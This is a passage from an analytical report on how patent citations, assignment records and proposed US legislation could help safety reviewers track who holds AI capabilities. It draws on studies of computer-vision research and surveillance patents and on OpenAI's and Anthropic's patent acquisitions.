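A text screen covers only what Tarn chose to write about its program. Citations add information from other people, because later applicants and examiners decide whether to cite Tarn's patent, and some of those applicants may be working on uses that Tarn never mentioned. If several patents on breaking into computers cited it, a reviewer would have a reason to look at it again, however harmless Tarn's description sounded.

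### What a citation records

A patent lists earlier work mainly to show what people already knew, which limits what the applicant can claim. Suppose a maker of car electronics applies for a patent on testing brake software with a language model. The examiner finds Tarn's patent and cites it because the two methods overlap, but the engineers who designed the brake test may never have heard of Tarn.

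The number of citations that come from applicants varies by patent office. American applicants must disclose any earlier work they know of that could affect whether they get the patent, and their lawyers often submit long lists to be safe. European applicants have a lighter duty to disclose, so most citations there come from the examiner's search. Recent American patents show which references the examiner added, so an analyst can count the applicant's separately. An applicant's citation is better evidence that the company knew of the earlier work, though a lawyer may have found it after the engineers had finished. An examiner's citation can still help a reviewer find other programs like Tarn's, because it shows that someone with technical training thought the two inventions were similar.

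People can also use an invention without citing it. A criminal who built the program from Tarn's patent would not apply for a patent on the result. A company that copied the method and kept its version secret would leave no citation either. The uses that most worry a safety reviewer are therefore among the least likely to appear in citation data.

Even a genuine citation doesn't show why somebody made it. *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (2024) traced papers on responsible AI into American patents and code repositories. The researchers looked for words such as "extension" and "use" that might reveal each citation's purpose, but they left purpose out of the analysis. *Interpreting Paper-to-Patent Citations in AI-Related PMC Articles* (2026) studied citations in the opposite direction, from scientific papers to patents, and called them selective traces whose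 meaning depends on how the paper uses the patent. Papers that cited a patent later received fewer citations from other papers than similar papers did, but more attention from later patents. A paper's influence on industry can evidently differ from its influence on science, and a patent citation is better evidence of influence on industry.

### Measuring influence

The simplest measure of a patent's influence is its number of forward citations, but older patents have had more time to collect them, and patents in some fields are cited more often than in others. Analysts therefore compare a patent with others of the same age and field. If Tarn's patent has six citations three years after its grant, and the average software-testing patent of that age has two, its adjusted score is six divided by two, or 3. A ten-year-old patent with 12 citations, in a group that averages 15, scores only 0.8,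 even though it has twice as many citations as Tarn's.

The generality index measures how widely the citing patents are spread across fields. It equals one minus the sum of the squared shares of those fields. Suppose ten patents cite Tarn's: four on software testing, three on network security, two on car electronics and one on medical devices. The index is then:

1 − (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 1 − 0.30 = 0.70

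If all ten citations came from one field, the index would be zero, and an even split across four fields would give 0.75. If an analyst draws one citation at random, puts it back and draws again, the index is the chance that the two come from different fields.

In *Measuring artificial intelligence*, Hötte and colleagues calculated the index for the AI patents that each of their four definitions selected. They also measured the average number of years between the grant of an AI patent and the grant of a patent citing it.

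| Definition of AI | Generality across broad fields | Average citation delay, 1990–99 (years) | Average citation delay, 2010–19 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 0.81 | 14.2 | 4.3 |
| Science citations | 0.77 | 13.3 | 4.2 |
| WIPO | 0.76 | 13.8 | 4.2 |
| USPTO classifier | 0.73 | 13.6 | 4.3 |

These scores are high, since a perfectly even spread over the nine broad sections of the classification system would give 0.89. But they depend on how finely the analyst divides the fields. With several hundred narrow classes, all four definitions score between 0.95 and 0.97, and the differences nearly disappear.

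Hötte and colleagues take the results as evidence that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or computing, which spreads through the economy and leads to inventions elsewhere. Comparing AI patents with other patents gives less clear support for this view. The full set of American patents scores higher on the index than any of the AI sets, probably because it covers every technology. But the average AI patent is cited in more fields than the average patent, which supports their view.

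A reviewer could use generality to estimate how widely a method might spread. If medical-device makers and car companies both build on Tarn's loop, restricting the original program would do little to contain the method. The index doesn't measure danger, and a harmless image-compression method could score just as high.

The delays in the table appear to shrink from 14 years to four because the data stop in 2019. A patent granted in 1992 had 27 years to collect citations, while one granted in 2015 had only four. The figures for the 1990s are therefore the better guide to how long influence takes to show, though they also leave out citations made after 2019.

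### Estimating how fast a technology improves

A reviewer with limited time would want to know which technologies are improving fastest. *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data* (Triulzi, Alstott and Magee, 2020) found that a technology's position in the citation network predicts its rate of improvement better than the other patent measures tested. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) applied a version of the method to almost every US patent granted between 1976 and mid-2015.

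The method measures a patent's centrality, meaning how many chains of citations run through it. If three earlier patents lead to Tarn's and four later ones build on it, Tarn's patent connects 12 pairs of earlier and later inventions. If nobody has built on it yet, it connects none. Some patents would look central just because they are old or belong to a busy field. The method corrects for this by comparing the real network with randomly shuffled versions, in which every patent keeps the same number of citations and much the same mix of ages and fields. Each patent then gets a score between 0 and 1.

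They then averaged the scores of all the patents in a technology and put the average, X, into a formula:

K = e^(aX + b) × e^(σ²/2)

K is the estimated yearly improvement rate. The researchers found a and b by fitting the formula to 30 technologies with long records of measured performance. The last term corrects for fitting the logarithm of the rate instead of the rate itself, and σ is the typical size of the errors in that fit. The formula assumes that each technology improves by a steady percentage every year, as computer chips did under Moore's law. Central technologies may improve faster because they can borrow advances from many other fields.

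Triulzi and colleagues validated their model by repeatedly fitting it to some of the technologies and testing its predictions on the others. Centrality accounted for 64% of the variation in improvement rates, which is a strong result for a single number taken from patents. With a sample of only 30 technologies, however, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, by the standard calculation for a correlation of this strength.

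Singh and colleagues divided the patents into 1,757 technologies and estimated that they improve by an average of 19% a year, with computer chips improving by 36.5%. The 20 fastest-improving technologies all involved software, led by the management of client-server networks at 228.8%. They also found little relation between the number of patents in a technology and its estimated rate of improvement, so a surge in AI patent applications is poor evidence that AI is improving faster.

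The software estimates need more caution than the rest. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that people have rarely, if ever, measured software performance over long periods, so there was little such data to fit the formula to. An improvement of 228.8% a year would multiply performance by nearly 150,000 in a decade, and it is hard to say what about a client-server network has improved that much. The estimates also exceed the measured rates for many algorithms. Software systems may improve faster than the algorithms inside them, but the formula may equally be overestimating their rates.

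Researchers have applied the method to subfields of AI because the field lacks a long record of measured performance, but without that record they can't check the results. The subfields that stand out in their results are rule-based machine learning, multi-task learning, meta-learning, and knowledge representation. Much of the progress in language models came from training larger networks on more data, which a ranking of subfields can't identify because scale isn't a subfield.

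Test scores are hard to use as a measure of AI progress because the rate of improvement depends on how the score is expressed. If a model's error rate on a test falls from 20% to 10% in a year, an analyst could report a 100% improvement, because the number of questions per mistake doubles, or a 12.5% improvement, because the share of correct answers rises from 80% to 90%. With that much choice, almost any estimate from patents would fit some measure of progress. The centrality method may help to compare established technologies, but a reviewer shouldn't use it to predict when an AI system will become dangerous.

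### From computer-vision papers to surveillance patents

The fullest safety-related use of citations is a study of surveillance. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature* in 2025) traced what happened to research in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images and video. It linked more than 19,000 papers from the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020 to more than 23,000 patents that cited them.

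The links came from an existing dataset. A manual check found that over 99% of them were correct and that they covered 78% of the true links. A reviewer could therefore trust almost any individual link but would miss more than a fifth of the true ones.

Six researchers from computer vision and other disciplines then closely read 100 randomly drawn pairs of documents, each consisting of a paper from the 2010s and a patent citing it. For each document, they recorded the most specific kind of human data the technology was meant to extract, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

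| Most specific target | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Body parts, such as faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies | 36% | 38% |
| Places where people live or gather | 18% | 16% |
| Other personal data | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified | 9% | 13% |
| Only non-human data | 1% | 1% |

In total, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents dealt with data about people. The readers also found documents that obscured this. One paper described its subject as classifying objects and never mentioned humans in the main text, but tiny print in a figure showed that the "objects" included people. Some papers explicitly used "object" for both things and human body parts. A keyword search for "person" or "face" could miss such documents, which is a good reason to have people read at least a sample.

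Reading all 23,000 patents this way would have taken too long, so the team listed words that suggested surveillance and marked any patent containing at least one of them. It tested each word by reading ten randomly chosen patents that used it, and dropped unreliable words such as "store", which often referred to computer memory.

By this test, 50% of the patent-cited papers from the 1990s were cited in surveillance patents, compared with 79% of those from the 2010s. The number of papers cited in surveillance patents rose more than fivefold, while the number cited only in other patents stayed fairly stable. Among institutions with at least ten patent-cited papers, 74% had most of those papers cited in surveillance patents, as did 83% of countries. Kalluri and colleagues conclude that supporting surveillance is normal across the field rather than the work of a few rogue laboratories.

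### How much the word list can bear

The final list has 57 words and phrases. "Facial recognition", "license plate" and "prisoner" are good signs of surveillance, but the list also contains "hand", "face", "man", "office", "iris", "male", "female", "purchase" and "recommend". A patent on a factory camera might contain the phrase "on the other hand", or mention the face of a metal block, the iris that controls how much light enters a lens, or male and female electrical connectors. Any one of these words could be enough to mark the patent, wherever it appears in a long document.

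Testing ten patents per word reduces this problem but can't remove it. Even if all ten had been about surveillance, a word that was right only three-quarters of the time could have passed by luck. Small error rates also add up because a patent needs to match only one of the 57 words.

The list also misses patents. It marked a little over 11,000, or roughly half, while the close reading found that 86% of patents extracted data about people. For some patents the team could search only the abstract, and others used vague terms such as "object". Kalluri and colleagues therefore regard their count as a lower bound. That is reasonable if any extraction of data about people counts as surveillance, but under a narrower definition the count could be far too high. Running the word list on the 100 patents the team had already read would show how often the two methods agree.

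The rise from 50% to 79% may also partly reflect how papers are counted. A paper counts as used in surveillance if even one of the patents citing it contains a listed word. About 48% of the patents do, so if the matches were independent, a paper would have a 48% chance of counting with one citing patent, 73% with two and 86% with three. The share could therefore have risen substantially just because recent papers were each cited by more patents. Papers from the 1990s have had longer to collect citations, which would offset this effect, so its size is uncertain. Comparing the share of citing patents that contain a listed word in each decade would avoid the problem.

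Paper titles provide independent evidence that the field shifted towards people. Kalluri and colleagues compared titles from the two decades and found that words such as "shape", "edge" and "surfaces" gave way to "person", "action" and "semantic". Researchers wrote these titles themselves, so neither the citations nor the word list can have produced this change. The trend is probably real, but the figures of 50% and 79% are too uncertain to accept as stated.

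### From citation to use, and from use to harm

To conclude that a computer-vision paper contributed to harmful surveillance, a reviewer needs evidence that the inventors used the paper, that somebody built the invention, and that the resulting product hurt people. The study's documents mainly show what inventors said their technology could do.

A patent's citation of a scientific paper doesn't prove that the inventors relied on the paper. They may have cited it as background or to explain how their own method differs. Kalluri and colleagues also read the papers closely and found that they usually dealt with people. If a paper and a patent that cites it each describe a way of tracking pedestrians, the shared subject makes a connection more likely.

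The patents also do not show whether anyone built the invention. A company may file a patent to block a rival, or abandon the product after filing. One patent in the sample listed patrolling the border between the United States and Mexico as a possible use of its technology. This is good evidence that the applicant considered border surveillance a selling point, but a reviewer would need a contract, a product or a witness to show that any border agency used the technology.

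The inference from citations to harm depends most on definitions. Kalluri and colleagues define surveillance as gathering or attending to data that can be connected to other people. This definition could cover a car that detects pedestrians to avoid them or a camera that detects when an elderly person has fallen. In a brief on visual surveillance research, CSET notes that people often use such algorithms for harmless commercial purposes like tagging friends in photographs, although governments could also use them for repression.

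Kalluri and colleagues would answer that the mere possibility of being watched can make people afraid and lead them to censor themselves. They also looked for technologies that kept all the data under the control of the person it described, and found none in their sample. These are serious points, especially about cameras in public places. Still, a definition that covers nearly nine in ten of the patents doesn't help a safety reviewer decide which inventions to examine first.

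Jathan Sadowski took a more favourable view in a commentary for *Nature*. According to Nature Asia (2025), he thought the study revealed close ties between academic research and military, police and commercial surveillance. The study is valuable as a map of those ties because it covers a whole field and names the institutions involved.

A reviewer could adapt the method to a narrower danger, such as automated hacking. Security experts might start by choosing 50 papers on finding and exploiting software flaws. The reviewer would then collect every patent that cites those papers and have two people read each patent independently. This would produce a manageable list of companies, including some that don't describe their products as hacking tools. Most of the companies would probably sell defensive software, as Tarn does, so the list would provide leads for further questions.

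### Citation differences between countries

Citation counts also depend heavily on where a patent comes from. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025) examined AI patents granted worldwide between 2010 and 2023. Chinese applicants had 220,463 patents, which received about 651,000 citations, or roughly three each. American applicants had 80,371 patents, which received about 1.15 million citations, or roughly 14 each.

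Patents mostly cite others from the same country. About 91% of the citations to Chinese AI patents came from China, while 66% of those to American patents came from the United States. Chinese patents cited American ones about five times as often as American patents cited Chinese ones. European patents, however, cited American AI patents nearly three times as often as they cited European ones.

American citing habits can't be the main reason that American AI patents are cited more than Chinese ones. American applicants' long disclosure lists might explain part of the gap, since they add to the citations between American patents. But a fairer count, which leaves out citations from both countries and includes only those from Japan, South Korea and the European Union, raises the American lead per patent from about five times to 23 times. Patents from these places cited American AI patents 144,751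 times and Chinese ones 17,221 times.

*Owning the Intelligence* suggests that many Chinese patents cover small improvements, which fits the other evidence that Chinese applicants have favoured quantity. Differences in subject matter are an unlikely explanation, because the two countries' AI patents are spread across technical classes in very similar ways. Language probably also matters, since an examiner in Munich may never find a relevant patent that exists only in Chinese. In a statistical model that controlled for distance, wealth and the number of AI patents in each country, pairs of countries that shared an official language exchanged about 56% more citations than other pairs.

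*Owning the Intelligence* also estimated how long patents take to receive their first citation, adjusting for those too new to have had much time to be cited. About 15% of American AI patents remained uncited, compared with 37% of Chinese and 40% of South Korean ones. The study treats quick and frequent citation as a sign of quality, but notes earlier research in which citations, renewal fees and stock market reactions often gave conflicting results about which patents were good.

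Ranking patents worldwide by citations would push Chinese inventions towards the bottom whether or not they were dangerous. An unimportant American patent could outrank a Chinese method for automated hacking that few foreign examiners had seen. Comparing patents only with others from the same country, field and year would reduce this bias, but it would also hide any real differences in quality between those groups.

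### Linking papers and patents by their text

Analysts can also connect documents that don't cite each other. The DeepInnovationAI dataset links AI papers to AI patents with similar text. Such methods represent each text as a list of numbers and compare the lists, as CSET did when it grouped patents into clusters. If a university paper described a loop much like Tarn's, the two documents would get a high similarity score even if Tarn had never cited the paper.

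This avoids several weaknesses of citations. It works as soon as a patent application becomes public, can cross languages, and doesn't depend on what lawyers or examiners decided to list. A reviewer worried about a new paper could search for similar patent applications the day the paper appeared, and repeat the search as more were published.

Similarity is weaker evidence of influence, however, because two teams can reach the same idea independently or describe different ideas in the same fashionable terms. Even a low error rate can also produce many false links. A million papers and a million patents make a trillion pairs, so if one unrelated pair in a million passed the threshold, the dataset would contain a million false links. A high score is a good reason to read two documents side by side, and a citation between them would strengthen the case that one led to the other.

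### Why the newest inventions have too few citations to rank

A citation to Tarn's patent can appear only after another inventor develops something related, files an application and waits for it to become public. Kalluri and colleagues allowed about four years for patents to cite a paper. The number of papers with a citing patent suddenly fell by nearly half for those published in 2018, so they left the most recent years out of their comparison over time. Singh and colleagues waited three years after each grant before measuring centrality.

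Early rankings are unreliable even when citations are a sound measure, because the counts are small. Suppose an important patent attracts one citation a year on average and an ordinary patent attracts one every two years, with the citations arriving at random. After one year, 37% of the important patents would have no citations and 39% of the ordinary ones would have at least one. In a comparison of one patent of each kind, the important one would be ahead less than half the time, mostly because of ties. After ten years, it would be ahead nearly nine times in ten.

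Adjusting for age makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't solve this problem because it adds no information. If the average patent in a group has half a citation, a single citation gives a patent a score of 2, and that citation may come from an examiner who noticed a passing resemblance. The generality index is even less reliable for new patents. A patent with one citation always scores zero and a patent with two can't score above 0.5, so new inventions look narrow. Hötte and colleagues therefore warn against reading much into the apparent fall in generality at the end of their data.

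A new patent's own references are available immediately, so Triulzi and colleagues measured the centrality of the patents that a technology cites instead of waiting for later patents to cite it. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) describes an earlier formula that combined the average publication date of a technology's patents with the number of citations they received in their first three years, so it still required waiting for later patents.

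Backward references can show which earlier methods for finding software flaws Tarn's program resembles, but they can't distinguish it from a weaker program built on the same ideas, because both applications would cite much the same patents.

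## What transfers and commercial records reveal about who holds a capability

Citations can suggest who is building on Tarn's program. To test the program, a reviewer also has to find out who owns it and who can run it, and by then it may no longer be Tarn. Public records at the patent office partly document patent sales, and other records sometimes show whether anyone is using an invention.

### How a sale gets into the records

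Suppose Tarn sells its patent to Harrow Systems, another made-up company. Harrow's lawyers send the USPTO a copy of the contract, or an extract, with a cover sheet listing the seller, buyer, patents, signing date and type of deal. *The USPTO Patent Assignment Dataset* (Marco, Myers and colleagues, 2015) describes a research database built from about 6 million such records from 1970 to 2014. By 2023, the database had grown to 10.0 million transactions involving roughly 17.8 million patents and applications, according to the USPTO's *Patent Assignment Data for Academia and Researchers*.

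The database doesn't include prices, and it depends on buyers choosing to record their purchases. The law gives them a reason to do so, but Marco and colleagues found no court case in which a buyer had lost a patent by failing to record the purchase, so this incentive may be weaker than it looks.

Half of the transfers that were recorded reached the patent office within 21 days of signing, although the average was 182 days because some parties waited years. An official could therefore learn of many sales within weeks if the patent or application was already public. Mergers and name changes took much longer to appear.

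### Separating real sales from routine paperwork

About 82% of the records appear to be transfers of inventions from employees to their employers rather than sales. Until September 2012, American law treated the inventors as the first owners of an application, so a company needed a transfer from its own engineers. Since then, an employer has been able to apply in its own name.

The category that includes ordinary sales makes up only 11% of the records, and mergers make up another 0.6%. These deals often cover several patents at once, so the two categories account for larger shares of the patents and applications involved, at 20% and nearly 3% respectively.

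The cover sheet usually describes both an employee's transfer and a sale as an "assignment". To tell them apart, Marco and colleagues assumed that an assignment came from an employee if it met three conditions:

- It was the earliest recorded transaction for that invention.
- It covered no other patent or application.
- The parties signed it before the office granted the patent or the applicant gave up.

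This rule works for a typical corporate invention but would misclassify some sales that a safety reviewer might care about. If Tarn applied in its own name and then sold the pending application to Harrow, the sale could meet all three conditions and be counted as an employee transfer. This error is especially likely when small startups sell new inventions. A reviewer can catch it by checking whether the seller is one of the named inventors.

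Loans can make a lender look like the owner of a patent. A company can pledge patents as security for a loan, and the lender becomes the owner only if the borrower defaults and the lender seizes them. The records show two transactions between Anvil International and Bank of America, signed on the same day in October 2005 and covering the same 13 patents. They describe one as an assignment and the other as a security interest. The bank released its claim in 2010, so it probably never owned the patents, but a program that read only the assignment would have listed it as the owner.

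Even a careful reader can't always tell who owns a patent. One patent from the early 1990s has twelve recorded transactions, including loans from three lenders, a merger and a sale, and ended up with the patent-holding company Intellectual Ventures. Marco and colleagues chose it as an example of a fairly complete history but couldn't tell whether Nippon Steel still owned a share.

### Which patents change hands

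Between 1998 and 2010, about 4 to 4.5% of the American patents in force changed hands each year through a recorded assignment or merger. The rate was about 6% in computing and communications, and 8 to 14% in most years for business methods and software. Marco and colleagues do not report AI separately, so software is the closest comparison.

If a tenth of software patents were transferred at random each year, about 41% would have a new owner within five years. The true figure is probably lower because some patents are sold repeatedly. Still, the owner named on a software patent could easily be out of date by the time a reviewer reads it.

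Many transfers also happen early. Among the newest patents in the study, 15 to 20% of those in computing, drugs and chemicals had changed hands before the USPTO granted them.

Patents that owners consider valuable seem to sell more often. Of the patents whose owners paid all three renewal fees, 8.8% changed hands in roughly the first three years after grant, compared with 7.4% of those whose owners paid only the first fee. In the next four years the figures were 8.0% and 4.0%. Marco and colleagues suspect that part of this wider gap comes from buyers who didn't record buying patents they meant to let lapse. The unrecorded sales may therefore involve mostly patents of low commercial value, but those patents could still describe dangerous methods.

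A purchase doesn't show that the buyer wants to use the technology. Charles River Associates' *IP Literature Watch September 2025* (2025) summarises a European Commission study of 8,314 listed companies from 2008 to 2020. Companies that bought innovative subsidiaries with patents raised their markups, the gap between price and cost, by 2% on average. This appeared to be mainly because the patents protected them from competitors.

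Purchases can also change rankings suddenly. The financial technology company Circle bought more than 680 blockchain patent families from IBM, and The Paypers' *Circle acquires IBM blockchain patent portfolio* reports Circle's claim that this made it the largest holder of blockchain patents in the United States. Ranking companies by patents owned would make Circle's blockchain research appear to have grown suddenly, although the company had only bought existing inventions.

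### What OpenAI bought from Rain and Rockset

PatentVest reports that OpenAI acquired the chip startup Rain in 2024, along with 16 hardware patents. But according to The Information's *OpenAI Acquired Patents from Altman-Backed AI Chip Startup Following Failed Acquisition*, OpenAI considered buying Rain but acquired only some of its patents. Rain had failed to find a buyer, and almost all its employees had left. The article describes Rain as founded in 2017 and eight years old, which suggests the sale happened around 2025.

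By acquiring only Rain's patents, OpenAI gained the right to stop others from using designs that anyone could already read about. The patents focus on doing AI calculations close to a chip's memory, which reduces the time and power needed to move data. If OpenAI had bought the whole company, it might also have gained engineers who knew how to build the chips.

OpenAI's history with Rain gives little reason to read the purchase as a sign that OpenAI planned to use such chips. In 2019 OpenAI signed a nonbinding letter of intent to spend $51 million on Rain's chips once they were available. It never bought any, because the agreement depended on a successful pilot.

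PatentVest says that OpenAI bought the whole of Rockset in 2024, including four patents on searching and analysing data. Because the patents came with a working product, they are better evidence of something OpenAI could use than patents bought alone would be.

The assignment database would add the exact patents, sellers and signing dates to these accounts. The newest ready-made research files in USPTO's *Patent Assignment Dataset* date from 2023, before either deal, so an official would have to use the office's online search or its raw data. PatentVest's breakdown should be treated as provisional until checked against the recorded transfers, especially since its account of the Rain deal appears to be wrong.

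A simple count of OpenAI's patents would include these 20 purchased families, so the company would appear to have been designing chips since 2018, four years before it filed any patents of its own.

Searching by the owner named on each patent can cause the opposite error. TREA's *Suhas Kumar*, a list of one engineer's patents, includes two that the USPTO granted to Rain in 2023. Rain's name stays on the patents even if another company buys them, so a search for "OpenAI" would miss any that OpenAI now owns.

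### Anthropic's patents from IBM and Adept

GreyB lists 39 Anthropic patent documents in 18 families, while Lumenci counts 61 patents across eight jurisdictions and says Anthropic acquired most of them. GreyB ignores these purchases in its account of the company's history and so misreads the filing dates. It dates 22 of the 39 filings to between 2017 and 2020 and interprets the peak in 2020 as a strong push in innovation, even though it gives 2021 as the year Anthropic was founded.

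PatentVest explains the early dates by noting that patent-office records name IBM on the oldest patents. The acquired patents cover subjects such as speech recognition, extracting information from documents, and protecting models from inputs designed to fool them. A reader who didn't know the patents were acquired might conclude that Anthropic began as a speech-recognition company, or credit it with safety research that someone else did.

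A patent on agents that operate a computer, granted to Anthropic by the USPTO in October 2025, appears to have originated at Adept, an AI startup, although PatentVest treats the patent's family as Anthropic's own work. The patent, which Justia reproduces as *Generation of agentic trajectories for training artificial intelligence agents*, builds on provisional applications with titles such as "Adept Recorder" and "Adept Workflow Language". Its background section includes a first-person account of why the writer and two co-founders started Adept. One of the inventors is David Luan, who was Adept's chief executive.

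The invention collects training data. Software running between a person and a program saves the screen before each action and translates the person's click or typing into a command. An agent can then learn from these pairs of screens and commands which command to give for a similar screen.

GreyB lists nine documents on this kind of agent, and its yearly table also shows nine Anthropic filings for 2024 and 2025. All nine probably come from Adept's work. If they do, and Anthropic bought the older patents as well, GreyB's list may contain no inventions by Anthropic's own engineers. The eight applications that IFI CLAIMS credited to Anthropic for 2025 would then also be mostly or entirely Adept's.

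According to *Amazon Onboards Adept*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Amazon hired two-thirds of Adept's employees, including Luan and four other co-founders, to work on agents that automate software tasks. Amazon also took a non-exclusive licence to Adept's models, datasets and other technology.

An official who used the patent to find the capability would have written to Anthropic, but Amazon had the models and most of the staff. The assignment records should show who sold the patents to Anthropic and when, but they wouldn't show Amazon's licence unless one of the parties had chosen to record it.

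### Signs that somebody is using an invention

Several kinds of record offer hints about commercial use, though the most direct ones are confidential.

| Record | Can the public see it? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Filings in several countries | Yes, once published | Where an owner expected the invention to be valuable |
| Renewal fees | Yes | That an owner thought the patent worth keeping |
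| Patent numbers on products | Yes, if the company marks them | Which product the company links to the patent |
| Licences | Only if someone records or announces them | Who else may use the invention |
| Statement of federal funding | Yes, in the patent | Which agency paid for the research |
| Invention report to a funding agency | Generally not when filed | That a funded invention exists |
| Report on use to a funding agency | No | Whether the recipient is using or licensing it |

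Purchased patents make the first two signs harder to interpret. GreyB lists eight Anthropic patent documents in Germany, Australia and Singapore, all on older subjects such as speech recognition and private training, and none on computer-using agents. The earlier owner probably chose where to file them, so the choice of countries is weak evidence of Anthropic's plans.

GreyB also says that all 39 documents are active. Six of them are US patents granted in 2021, so somebody must have paid the first renewal fees. Without the date of the sale, an analyst can't tell whether Anthropic or the previous owner decided to keep those patents.

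Product marking comes closest to linking a patent to something a reviewer could test. If Harrow chose to list Tarn's patent on its security scanner's web page, an official would know which product to ask for.

Licences would be more useful if more of them were public. They can also cover whole groups of companies. According to MLex's *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership*, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and the drug company Genentech have set up a commons for foundational AI patents to reduce legal disputes. If members may use one another's patents without buying them, every member can gain the right to use a method without a recorded sale.

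A patent lawsuit can make public a claim about what a company's systems do, and the court may test that claim. *US lawsuit against Anthropic highlights hidden value in aging AI patents* (Ritti, 2026) reports that the University of Tennessee's licensing arm sued Anthropic in July 2026 over two neural-network patents. Other inventors had cited the patents widely, but nobody had tried to enforce them before. These lawsuits are about money, so they are unlikely to reveal dangerous uses that have no commercial value.

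### Inventions made with federal money

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 requires universities and companies that receive federal research money to report an invention to the funding agency within two months after the inventor describes it in writing to their patent staff. The report can reach the agency before anyone files a patent application or publishes a paper. The agency can keep the report confidential while the recipient seeks a patent. It can later ask how the recipient is using or licensing the invention, and the law keeps those answers confidential too.

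A government reviewer could learn more from these reports than from anything the public can see, if the funding agencies were allowed to share them. The reports would help most with university research. The largest AI developers rely mainly on private money, so few of their methods would appear in them.

The public part of the system is the funding statement in the patent. For example, Sandia National Laboratories' *Neuromorphic computing architecture with dynamically accessible contexts*, filed in 2017, describes a brain-inspired computing design and names the Department of Energy contract that paid for it.

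Agencies must also record their own interests in patents with the USPTO, but many don't. Marco and colleagues found about 101,000 patents granted from 1981 to 2014 with either a statement of government funding or a recorded government interest. At most 42% had a recorded interest and about 82% had a funding statement, so an analyst should check both. A backlog of old agreements recorded all at once can also be mistaken for a trend. Around 2008, the National Institutes of Health recorded roughly 8,600 interests, some from agreements signed as early as 1981.

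### Transfers that leave no patent record

Amazon's deal with Adept gave it people and technology without a patent sale, and other AI companies have made similar moves. These may not appear in the assignment database, because employment contracts don't go into it. In 2025 Anthropic hired the team from Humanloop, a startup that made tools for developing AI applications. According to Lumenci, the deal left out Humanloop's intellectual property. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that carries out tasks through messaging apps.

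Inventors' names may reveal such moves later, when people apply for patents with a new employer. For instance, the TREA list links Suhas Kumar to both Rain and the organisation that runs Sandia National Laboratories. But this method would place Luan at Anthropic, because his name is on a patent that Anthropic owns.

Buying a whole company may leave no better record. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it had acquired Vercept to improve its Claude models' ability to use computers. GeekWire's *Anthropic acquires Vercept in early exit* describes Vercept's desktop agent, which ran on the startup's own model for understanding screens. Vercept said this model beat those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on tests of finding the right item on a screen. The announcement immediately identified the capability and its new owner. But any patent application Vercept had filed in the previous 18 months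 could still have been confidential, and Anthropic could have left older ones in Vercept's name.

A developer can also transfer a capability by releasing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who downloads them can run and modify the model on their own computers. The developer doesn't have to transfer a patent and may not know who has a copy.

Suppose Tarn rebuilt its program around a Chinese model with downloadable weights. A search of patent assignments would not reveal the change, because Tarn could run the model without buying any of its developer's patents.

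Selling access leaves the model with its developer. If Tarn let customers submit software through a website and sent back a list of flaws, each customer could find flaws without receiving Tarn's code or owning the patent. The public would see that Tarn offered the service but not who used it or how often. Tarn's customer records would show both. Tarn could also cut off a customer who misused the program, but not someone who had downloaded a copy.

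### Controlling who can own a patent

In June 2026, Representatives Scott Fitzgerald, John Moolenaar and Darrell Issa introduced a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives to restrict patents according to who owns them. The *Prohibiting Adversarial Patents Act of 2026* would stop the USPTO from granting patents to companies on three government lists, which cover Chinese military companies, firms tied to China's military industry, and makers of communications equipment considered a security risk. It would also make these companies' existing American patents unenforceable and deny them faster examination. The president could waive the ban for up to 180 days at a time.

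The sponsors of the Prohibiting Adversarial Patents Act want to stop hostile companies from using American patents to gain economic leverage. *Fitzgerald, Moolenaar, and Issa Introduce Legislation*, from the office of Rep. Scott Fitzgerald, gives the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei as an example. Crowell & Moring's *Prohibiting Adversarial Patents Act of 2026 (H.R. 9142)* says that the bill would affect AI, among other sectors, and that the House Judiciary Committee is reviewing it.

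The bill would give a safety reviewer little new information. The USPTO would compare owners with lists of companies the government already knows about. It would not assess what an invention can do, so an unlisted company could still patent a dangerous AI method. The ban also covers affiliates, but the office would have to discover those connections, which is difficult when companies hold patents through foreign subsidiaries.

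The bill would arguably make Tarn's patent unenforceable if a listed company bought it, because the buyer would become Tarn's "assign", the legal term for someone who receives a transfer. The office might not know about the sale, since recording it would still be voluntary, but a company that the new owner sued for infringement would have a strong reason to find out.

The bill's wording is less clear when a listed company sells a pending application to an unlisted one. The seller isn't the buyer's assign, so the buyer might still get the patent. A court could block the patent by treating the seller as the buyer's "privy", a broad term for someone who shares a legal interest, but the bill doesn't define the word.

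A companion bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Foreign Adversary Patent Disclosure Act* (2026), would produce more useful data. It would require applicants to identify any owner of the invention who had certain ties to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba in the previous five years. These ties include working for a company under a foreign adversary's control and receiving money from a state research fund. The rule would apply even to provisional applications, so the patent office would get the information long before publication. But applicants would disclose these ties only when they filed, so if Tarn sold its application to a Chinese state company a month later, the bill wouldn't require a new disclosure.

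Neither bill would stop a company from using its invention. The *Prohibiting Adversarial Patents Act* explicitly lets listed companies file applications and keep the patents they own, so the public could still read what they filed. Some companies would probably stop filing in the United States if they could no longer get an enforceable patent, and reviewers would lose part of the record. Making a patent unenforceable would also let American companies copy the method without paying, which could spread a dangerous invention further.

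Another bill, the *Preventing Research Ownership Transfer to External Competitive Threats Act of 2026*, introduced in February, would prohibit certain foreign governments from acquiring intellectual property rights in research by American universities. Those governments could still use the research by reading the published papers or hiring the researchers. Similarly, an American company can download and run a Chinese model without owning any rights to its training methods.

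## When patent signals arrive, and which capabilities they miss

Finding out who can run Tarn's program helps a reviewer only if it happens in time. A patent application normally becomes public after 18 months, but how much warning that gives depends on what people already knew and how soon somebody turned the invention into a product. We can measure this in three well-documented cases.

### The transformer

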